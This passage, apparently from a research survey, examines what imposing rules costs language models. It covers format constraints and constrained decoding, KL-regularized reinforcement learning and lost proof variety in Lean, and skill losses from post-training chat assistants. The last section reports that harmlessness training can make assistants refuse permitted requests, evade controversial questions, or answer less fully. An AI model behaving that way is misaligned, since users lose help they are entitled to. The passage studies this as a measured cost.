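Dang and colleagues improve on this by training a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model can compute its own chance of reaching a valid ending. They tested the method on function calls, in which a model requests data from other software. With 16 drafts, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.6%, but their most accurate version took about ten times as long per token as unconstrained writing. The correction also ensures that the text can finish within its token limit.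 Under plain masking, a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, and 4.6% of the JSON outputs were invalid even with 16 drafts.

Two other methods need less computation. AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, backtracks when most of the probability lies on forbidden tokens. In the PyTorch example, this lowers the probability of opening with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict, from the parser's position and the next token, whether the text will end up valid. A simple version was at least as close to g as masking on 12 of 14 grammars and ran about as fast.

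None of these methods can recover accuracy that the model loses before masking begins. If the request for JSON makes the model reason worse, even a perfect sampler will reproduce that worse reasoning.

### The same prompt with and without masking

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how much performance a model loses to the format request and to the decoder. It defines the format tax as a model's performance in free text minus its performance when it must use a given format. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had also worked on the Markov chain method, so the experiment tested an assumption behind some of their own research.

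The study tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four available only through their makers' servers. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three benchmarks had correct answers: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth, WritingBench, had 500 open-ended writing tasks. For mathematics, each format had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the model could still work through the problem.

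The prompts described the format with a formal grammar, worked examples or both. Lee and colleagues ran each prompt with and without masking. The drop in performance from free text to the unmasked run is due to the format request, and any further drop with masking is due to the decoder.

The table gives the average results, in percentage points, for the three tasks that have correct answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, masking was available only for JSON.

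| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change with the request alone | Change with request and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
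| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Lee and colleagues estimate that asking open-weight models for JSON lowers their scores by 3.9 points on average, and that masking lowers them by a further 1.6 points.

They also checked which losses were larger than chance would explain. For each combination of model, task and format, they used McNemar's test to compare the answers question by question, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The test leaves out questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. If the format made no difference, the remaining questions should switch from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one less than 5% of the time.

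Of the 72 combinations of six open-weight models, three tasks and four formats, 39 showed a significant effect. The format request alone produced the effect in 36 of the 39. Masking contributed to the effect in 15, and the effect appeared with masking alone in only 3.

This is good evidence that the request usually lowers scores more than masking does, but masking sometimes has a large effect that the averages don't show. When the six open-weight models had to answer the mathematics problems in JSON, they lost an average of 6.6 points with the request alone and 11.0 with masking added. SmolLM3-3B's loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8. A developer who needs a small model to answer mathematics problems in JSON has reason to worry about masking too.

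Masking raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. These accuracy figures count a correct answer even if its format is broken, so they do not measure the practical benefit of output that software can read. *The Constraint Tax (2026)* describes a risk, particularly for small models, of a "wrong answer, valid schema", which a program that checks only the format will accept.

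### Separating lost skill from scoring errors

A formatted answer can be correct and still fail an automatic check. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that one fixed set of answers to grade-school mathematics problems scored from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three rules picked out the final number.

Lee and colleagues had the same trouble with MATH-500. Their first scoring program rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it had "3,5,7". These errors were more common in formatted outputs than in free text, so formatting appeared to reduce skill more than it did. They replaced the program with a judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, which compared each response with the answer key. The average loss on mathematics shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so scoring errors had caused about a third of the apparent loss. GPT-5.4-nano was also one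 of the ten models under test, which is not ideal. However, the main findings also hold for the science questions and logic puzzles, which needed no judge because their answers were single letters.

To test whether scores in the writing task were lower because of how LaTeX commands look, Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, score each LaTeX document twice, once as written and once with the markup removed. Qwen3-32B scored 6.8 points below its free-text score with the markup and 7.8 below without it. For Qwen3-8B the drops were 13.7 and 10.1 points, so the markup may explain about a quarter of that model's loss, but most of the decline in both models was in the prose itself.

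About 71% of formatted outputs were shorter than the same model's free-text answers, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text became wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40% of the time when it changed most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without masking. This suggests that asking for a format leads models to write out less of their reasoning, or to reason differently, even when the template leaves room for the reasoning.

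### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If the model loses accuracy by reasoning and formatting at once, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues had each open-weight model answer in free text, with no mention of a format, and then asked it to convert the answer to the required format. Compared with answering in one step, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On mathematics, for example, Qwen3-8B's loss shrank from 8 points to 1.

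Some results were above the free-text baseline. Qwen3-8B beat it by 7 points on the science questions, which is more than recovering the accuracy lost to the format could explain. The second step may have given the model another chance to settle on an answer, so the gain of 6.8 points probably overstates how much of the loss came from the format.

Some models can also separate the two tasks by writing hidden reasoning before their visible reply. This "thinking" mode significantly improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. In writing, however, the loss stayed about the same or grew. The two-step method recovered much of the loss in writing for most models, but roughly doubles the number of tokens.

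The second step produces outputs in the required format, and their answers are about as accurate as those in free text. Most of the format tax therefore comes from how the model tries to meet the requirement, not from the requirement itself.

### Closed models and the failure of GPT-5.4-nano

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format, and two of them improved on the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano gained 13.5 points with JSON. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of these gains and found that the free-text failures were mostly real reasoning errors, so the template seems to have helped the model work through the clues in order. The models' makers do not disclose enough about training to show why these models cope better.

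Under masking, GPT-5.4-nano did well with JSON but much worse with other formats, losing 59.4 points on mathematics with XML and 28.7 with LaTeX. Its outputs became much shorter, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. On one XML prompt with masking, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4-nano's training for structured output concentrated on JSON. The decoder clearly caused these losses, since the same prompts without masking lowered the model's score by less than 3 points.

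### How much the template demands

*The Format Tax* used simple templates. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much longer one that asked for the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and several other fields. On hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, although its performance had not dropped in Lee and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan concludes that a format lowers performance only a little when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the problem already uses all its capacity.

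A longer template also means a longer prompt, so Fan added a control that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with this prompt, which leaves 28 points of its loss to the JSON format. Much of that came from the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from raising it, so something else must explain its loss.

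Shorter templates removed most of the problem. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score in that batch. This largely explains why the two papers disagree about the same model. But when the template had room only for an answer, GPT-4o dropped from about 56% to 17%, because it could no longer write out its reasoning. Letting the model reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini, in line with Lee and colleagues' results.

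Fan's evidence about the strongest models is weaker. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 9% of the time. The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is also weak. When Fan later repeated the test with the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

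Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found that output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios and suggested that other differences between the prompts may explain earlier findings. Fan likewise found that no format significantly changed any model's accuracy on easy grade-school problems. A survey of mostly easy scenarios could therefore miss a large drop in accuracy on hard ones.

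### Can masking itself do harm?

In the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", Verma reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. However, Verma limits the book's claims to the models, tasks and software tested, so this result may not hold for the models that Lee and colleagues used. The two positions are also closer than they sound, because masking greatly reduced performance on mathematics in JSON in Lee and colleagues' own tests.

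Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) blame the prompt in *Constrained Decoding*. They also argue that masking cannot hurt if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof rests on the formula for masking. None of the factors Z₁, Z₂ and so on can exceed 1, so dividing by them never makes a valid text less likely. In the three-digit example, the probability of every valid string rose from 1/8 to 1/4 or 1/2. If the correct answer is a valid text, masking therefore makes it at least as likely as before.

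The proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed and that only one text counts as correct, so a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues counted such answers as right, and by that standard masking can do harm, because it removes right answers along with wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues accept that masking could help or hurt when it also covers the reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues found that masking usually helped, but often because the mask contained extra information about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers, which excluded some wrong ones. After the same free reasoning, masking raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in JSON from 67.3% to 68.9%. They found that information about the answer gave more consistent gains than the format rule itself.

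The better way to count depends on the use. If software cannot read a malformed reply, a right answer inside it is useless, so masking is worthwhile even if it loses a few right answers. Someone asking whether the model can still do mathematics should count every right answer, including those in malformed replies.

### A large distortion that can leave the content intact

A chat model rarely replies in JSON unless asked. If one in a million of its unconstrained replies is valid JSON, then Z is 0.000001 and the intrinsic distortion is 13.8 nats, more than twice that of requiring the word "amazing". Yet a system could let the model answer freely and copy each answer into a JSON field, and it would get exactly as many questions right as before. Its divergence from the base model would still be at least 13.8 nats, so KL divergence does not measure lost ability.

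This copying system also need not be close to g, which contains only the replies the base model would have written in JSON anyway. Those rare replies might be more or less accurate than the model's usual prose. The user wants to keep the content of the prose replies that the rule excludes, and matching g does nothing to preserve it.

The intrinsic distortion also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a format, the open-weight models in *The Format Tax* produced valid output 55.7% of the time. At that acceptance rate, the distortion left for the decoder to add is only 0.59 nats. The request has already caused most of the change in format and, in these models, most of the loss in accuracy.

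Following the format rule also doesn't show that a model's answers are still correct. On the same prompt, GPT-5.4-nano returned placeholder answers and GPT-5-nano returned worked solutions, both in valid XML. Checking the format alone would have missed the 57-point difference in their accuracy.

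## Keeping only correct proofs: accuracy gained, variety lost

A valid JSON reply can still contain a wrong answer, but in formal mathematics a program can check the answer itself. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof written as code only if every step follows. Lean's check is therefore exact, unlike the classifier that judged happy endings, and researchers can measure a model's ability by counting the problems it solves.

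Producing correct proofs is both what this rule requires and the skill developers want to keep. The ideal distribution g contains only correct proofs, so it is always right on any problem the base model can solve at all. The rule therefore cannot lower accuracy, and if a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model, the training caused the loss.

### What the KL penalty aims at

Developers usually train models on such problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes proofs, each correct one earns a reward v(y) = 1 and each incorrect one earns 0, and the algorithm makes rewarded proofs more likely. Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Training a model π then means maximizing

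(average of v(y) under π) − β KL(π||a),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as matching a target distribution:

p(y) = a(y) exp(v(y)/β) / C,

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of p(y) is log a(y) + v(y)/β − log C, so the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π||p) = KL(π||a) − (average of v(y) under π)/β + log C.

Multiplying the right side by −β gives the training objective plus a constant, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from p.

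The target multiplies the probability of every correct proof by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling, so correct proofs keep their relative odds. As β approaches 0, the probability of an incorrect proof approaches 0 and the target approaches g. If half of the base model's proofs are correct, the target is 73% correct at β = 1 and 99.3% correct at β = 0.2. Harder problems need a smaller β to reach the same accuracy. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% requires a β of 0.45 if the base model is right half the time, but 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time.

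At exactly β = 0 there is no single target, because every model that is always correct earns the full reward.

### Forward and reverse KL

The penalized objective minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π||p), which puts the trained model π first. DPG, the training method behind GUARD, uses the forward KL, KL(p||π), which puts the target p first. The two divergences give different rankings of imperfect models.

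Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible outputs, the second of which is invalid. The base model produces all three almost equally often, so g gives the two valid outputs 50% each. The table shows how far three models are from g. The first two models come from their example, and the third is an extreme case, a model that always produces the same valid output.

| Model | Probabilities of the three outputs | Forward KL (α → 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | Reverse KL (α → 1) |
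|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 3.47 | infinite |
| Mostly valid but lopsided | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.33 | infinite |
| One valid output only | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 2.16 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The forward KL is infinite for the repetitive model, because g produces an output that this model never does. The base model therefore scores better on forward KL, although a third of its outputs are invalid. The reverse KL is infinite for any model that sometimes produces invalid outputs, but only 0.69 nats for the repetitive model, which drops half of the valid outputs. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, the reverse KL stays finite because the target p still gives invalid outputs a little probability.

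The middle columns show α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL to the reverse KL as α goes from 0 to 1:

D(π, g) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α g(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the result is finite for all three models. Raising α gives more weight to broken rules and less to lost variety. The base model ranks first at α = 0.25, the lopsided model at 0.5 and the repetitive model at 0.9.

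Kruszewski and colleagues built a training method, α-DPG, on this family. It rewards an output by

(g(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10. An incorrect proof always gets −1, and a correct proof that the model writes exactly as often as g gets 0. Suppose the model writes another correct proof 16 times less often than g does. At α = 0.25 its reward is 7, so training strongly encourages the neglected proof. At α = 0.999 its reward is only 0.003, and almost nothing matters except whether a proof is correct. At α = 0 the method becomes DPG, apart from the cap, which Kruszewski and colleagues added because training was unstable at low α without it.

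### The Lean experiment

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned to write Lean code. Kruszewski and colleagues took 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection, kept 200 for testing and trained on the rest. Every run had 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step.

The experiment compared α-DPG with several reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard GRPO run had no penalty (β = 0), as is now common when a program can verify answers. Another run had a penalty with β = 0.1.

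The measure of success was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has made n attempts and c were correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. The researchers drew 256 attempts per problem, so pass@1 is the average share of correct attempts, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof.

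Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. On a test with two problems, a model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time scores 10% on pass@1 and almost 100% on pass@256.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
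| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty raised single-attempt accuracy by almost 15 points, but the base model did better when both were given 16 attempts. Lowering α in α-DPG reduced single-attempt accuracy but increased coverage, and α = 0.25 had the best coverage of all the methods. α-DPG had no clear advantage at intermediate balances of accuracy and coverage, where GRPO with an extra reward for unlikely proofs did about as well as α-DPG with α = 0.9.

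The test set has 200 problems, so each one counts for half a percentage point. GRPO lost coverage of a net 11 problems, while α-DPG with α = 0.25 covered only four more than the base model. The evidence that GRPO reduced coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that α-DPG increased it.

### Problems that became unsolved

After training with α = 0.25, the model solved seven problems that the base model had missed in 256 attempts, but missed three that the base model had solved. GPG, another reinforcement learning method, gained three problems and lost 14, and had the same 81.0% coverage as GRPO. The paper's chart shows 24 newly unsolved problems for GRPO, but this does not match the coverage in its table, so the exact number is uncertain.

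"Unsolved" here means that 256 attempts produced no correct proof. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average would fail all 256 about 28% of the time, so luck probably explains some of the changes. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the imbalance between 14 losses and three gains.

The proofs also became more alike. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the entropy of the premises, the earlier theorems that a proof cites. The base model's entropy of 4.14 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 63 premises. That number fell to about 13 for GRPO without a penalty, but only to about 48 for α = 0.25. Models with more varied proofs generally had better coverage and lower accuracy on single attempts. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

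They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model could already do rather than creating fundamentally new abilities. Their direct evidence is limited to 16 solutions per model to that one problem, all of which the base model already assigned a high probability. According to *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when base models overtook their trained versions on mathematics and coding tests if both had many attempts.

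The conclusion depends heavily on which model counts as the base. The same 2026 paper reports that DeepSeek's prover solved no theorems before it was fine-tuned on proofs, however many attempts it was given. That fine-tuning had therefore added a great deal of ability before this experiment began.

### Is the target or the training to blame?

Kruszewski and colleagues consider g a sound target and attribute the loss of variety to the divergence used to approach it. In their view, training with the reverse KL causes a model that cannot match g to concentrate on a few correct outputs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives the same explanation and proposes training that approximates the forward KL.

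GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself often lacks variety, so that even perfect training would produce a narrow model. They point out that the forward and reverse KL lead to the same result if a model is flexible enough to match its target. Their argument rests on the odds between two outputs with rewards r(y) and r(y′):

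log(p(y)/p(y′)) = log(a(y)/a(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

A small β greatly magnifies even a slight difference in reward. With a β of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output about 10^43 times as likely as another that the base model produced equally often. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's odds whatever the value of β, so a correct answer that was rare in the base model stays rare compared with common correct ones.

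For proofs, where every correct answer earns the same reward, the two papers therefore have the same target but define lost variety differently. Kruszewski and colleagues compare a trained model with g, which keeps the base model's relative odds among correct proofs. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability, and by that standard g can be too narrow.

GRPO's lower coverage must come from the way training changed the shared weights, which made correct proofs of some unfamiliar problems much rarer. The target p cannot explain the loss, because on every problem it gives correct proofs at least as much total probability as the base model does. A model that matched p would score at least as well as the base model at every k. Without a penalty there is no single target, but any model that earns the full reward is always correct, so its pass@k would be 100% even if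 it produced only one correct proof per problem.

The penalized run also seems to have stopped far from its target. At β = 0.1, the formula gives a target that is more than 99% correct on any problem the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, but the trained model's proofs were correct only 60.7% of the time. This may be partly because the test problems were new to the model. Still, the run may have kept good coverage more because it moved only a little from the base model than because it matched a good target.

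An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that training can lose variety that the target contains. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model preferred. The target keeps the base model's odds, so it cannot explain why the other answer disappeared completely, unless that answer was already extremely rare. It also cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

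Their remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), gives correct but unlikely answers a larger reward, chosen so that all good answers have equal probability in the new target. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. This shows that changing the target can help, but not that the old target caused the collapse, since the extra reward could also offset a fault in training. Equal probability is a questionable goal for proofs. There are far more ways to write a long, padded proof than a short one, so if all of them were equally likely, most of the proofs produced would be padded.

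*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a third explanation, that maximizing average reward itself causes the collapse. It argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this effect and needs careful tuning. The Lean results are compatible with this explanation, because GRPO lost coverage without a penalty and kept it with one.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

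Dymetman, one of Kruszewski's co-authors, studied a case small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output is valid if the first and last symbols match. About 35% of the base model's outputs are valid. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it chooses the last symbol without access to the first and therefore cannot represent g.

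At β = 0.2, training by reverse KL put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can write by repeating its last symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The best forward KL solution for this kind of model kept more variety but obeyed the rule only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. The choice of divergence can therefore matter a great deal when the model is restricted.

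The model's restriction explains only part of the collapse. Dymetman repeated the training with a model that could use both earlier symbols and so could match g exactly, but it still collapsed when β was very small. Since the target was varied and the model could match it, the path that training took must have caused this collapse.

A test on a real language model would need to vary the target and the divergence separately. Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers in the ratio 60 to 40. Researchers could train it towards g by reverse KL and by forward KL, then repeat both runs with a target that gives the answers equal probability. If the target determines variety, both runs towards g should end near 60 to 40 and the other two near 50 to 50. If the divergence determines it, the reverse KL runs should lose an answer under either target, while the forward KL runs should keep both.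 Repeating the test with a rule that the model cannot follow exactly would show how much the results depend on the model's limits.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Kruszewski and colleagues held the target fixed and varied the divergence, and coverage rose from 81.5% at α = 0.999 to 88.5% at α = 0.25. This is good evidence that the target alone does not determine coverage. GX-Chen and colleagues varied the target but did not train by forward KL towards g. They tried a forward KL penalty, which they prove is not equivalent to minimizing the forward KL to any fixed target.

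Even the full test would not show whether the reverse KL leads to a poor final solution or only to a poor training path. To find out, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training. If the resulting model keeps more variety than one trained at high α from the start, the path matters, but if both keep about the same variety, the final solution matters more.

### From proofs to safety rules

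The Lean experiment used one base model and one kind of task, and Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about other tasks or larger models. Developers often train chat assistants with scores for human preference instead of pass-or-fail rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues' point about small differences in reward applies to those scores.

The model with the best coverage also broke the rule more often. At α = 0.25, 38% of its attempts were incorrect, compared with 30% for GRPO without a penalty and 28% for α = 0.999. In theorem proving, incorrect attempts only waste computing time, because Lean discards them and one correct proof is enough. If the rule were "cause no harm", each failure could be a harmful reply to a user.

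Kruszewski and colleagues raise this concern and suggest GUARD, which ends with a rejection step, as a possible solution. But a harm classifier is less reliable than Lean, so the more often a model breaks the rule, the more harmful replies the classifier is likely to miss.

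## Harmless chat assistants: lost skills, needless refusals and unhelpful answers

Developers of chat assistants rely on people or other models to judge harmlessness, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. The assistant must also translate, explain and write code, and training it to be harmless can damage these unrelated skills. Training can also leave the skills intact but make the model refuse requests that the harmlessness rule permits, or answer them less fully than it could.

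### The first measurements

Alignment researchers spoke of an alignment tax before anyone had measured one in a chat assistant. Paul Christiano, for example, used the term in a 2019 talk for what is lost by insisting that an AI system be aligned. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a loss in language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They began each task with a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests but slightly raised those of large models. It slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and so did training a model to behave as if the prompt were there.

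Ouyang and colleagues reported a clearer loss in OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written, then had contractors rank several replies to the same prompt. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag) and translating French to English.

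The training already included a KL penalty like the one in the Lean experiment. That penalty covers only replies to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts never call on. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that training maximizes:

(penalized reward) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text), with γ = 27.8.

The new term favors models that still predict ordinary text from the original training data. Scores recovered at least partly on all the affected tests, rising above GPT-3's on HellaSwag but staying somewhat below GPT-3's on the reading tests and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it gave up much of the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Since a different training method recovered much of the loss with little reduction in reward, imperfect training must have caused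 that part of the loss. InstructGPT is also weak evidence about safety in particular, because the contractors who labeled the training data were told to put helpfulness first.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models directly to be harmless. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The researchers trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge.

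The small models scored much lower than before. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher when they saw only the question and about the same when the prompt also included solved examples. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer is wanted, so the gain probably came from understanding the task better rather than from new knowledge.

In large models, the drawbacks were more visible in the replies themselves. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant often evaded controversial questions and could keep evading for the rest of a conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

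### Base and aligned models in 2026

Recent comparisons find losses that the benchmarks of 2022 did not cover, including one in grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 4 (31B) before and after post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The test has 121,305 sentence pairs across many languages. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model passes if it prefers the grammatical one. The base model passed 92.7% of the pairs and the assistant 81.1%.

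That drop of 11.6 points is a net figure, since post-training lost 14.5% of the items and gained 2.9%. Most of the losses were on items where the base model had only a weak preference for the right sentence. Losses were also more common for rarer forms. The assistant lost 37.4% of items on the dual, a form that some languages use for exactly two things, but 11.7% of those on the third person. These items test preferences between sentences that someone else wrote, so an assistant that ranks a few pairs wrongly may still write good sentences of its own.

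Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several base models on 22,267 factual questions and found between 38 and 104 highly confident errors in each. Post-training multiplied these errors. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.7 percentage points to 26.4 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and it grew by almost the same amount in Llama-3.1-8B. A test that counts only right answers would miss this change, but it would affect users who rely on the model's confidence.

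The largest comparison measured how well models predict people's decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions by human players. The games involved bargaining over a sum of money, buying from a seller who might lie, negotiating a price, and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next moves, such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair, they counted a win for the model whose probabilities correlated better with the real decisions.

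| Setting | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or the chat format that only the aligned model had trained on, so their advantage did not come from the prompt format. Telling the models to think like a selfish player or to predict what a human would do also made little difference.

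Aligned models predicted people's behavior better than base models in one-shot games and lotteries, and in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. From the second round on, base models predicted much better. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias, in which alignment shifts predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends. In one-shot games, people behave roughly as game theory recommends, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to the theoretical solution (a correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for base models). Over many rounds, people bluff and retaliate, which base models predict better.

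Shapira and colleagues argue that general forgetting cannot be the cause, because it would have made aligned models worse everywhere. This is a fair argument against uniform damage, but it does not exclude narrower damage, such as weaker use of long histories, and they accept that other mechanisms remain possible. The counts are also weaker evidence than they appear, since many pairs come from the same model family and are not independent. The researchers excluded about half of the possible comparisons in the first four games because a model put too little probability on the available moves or because neither model predicted people well, but the base models kept their lead at every cutoff tried for these exclusions.

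*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models were less human-like than their base models in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A harmlessness rule does not force any of these losses, because the answers "accept" and "reject" are both harmless, as are both sentences in a grammar test. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, hold a conversation and please their users. Comparing base and aligned models measures the combined effect of all this training, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from training for safety.

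*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) better isolates the effect of one safety measure, which is adding text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data. Models trained this way averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven benchmarks. MMLU and instruction following hardly changed, while some reasoning scores fell. The paper calls this a minimal safety tax and notes that a different ordering of the training data may explain part of the variation.

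### How researchers look for lost helpfulness

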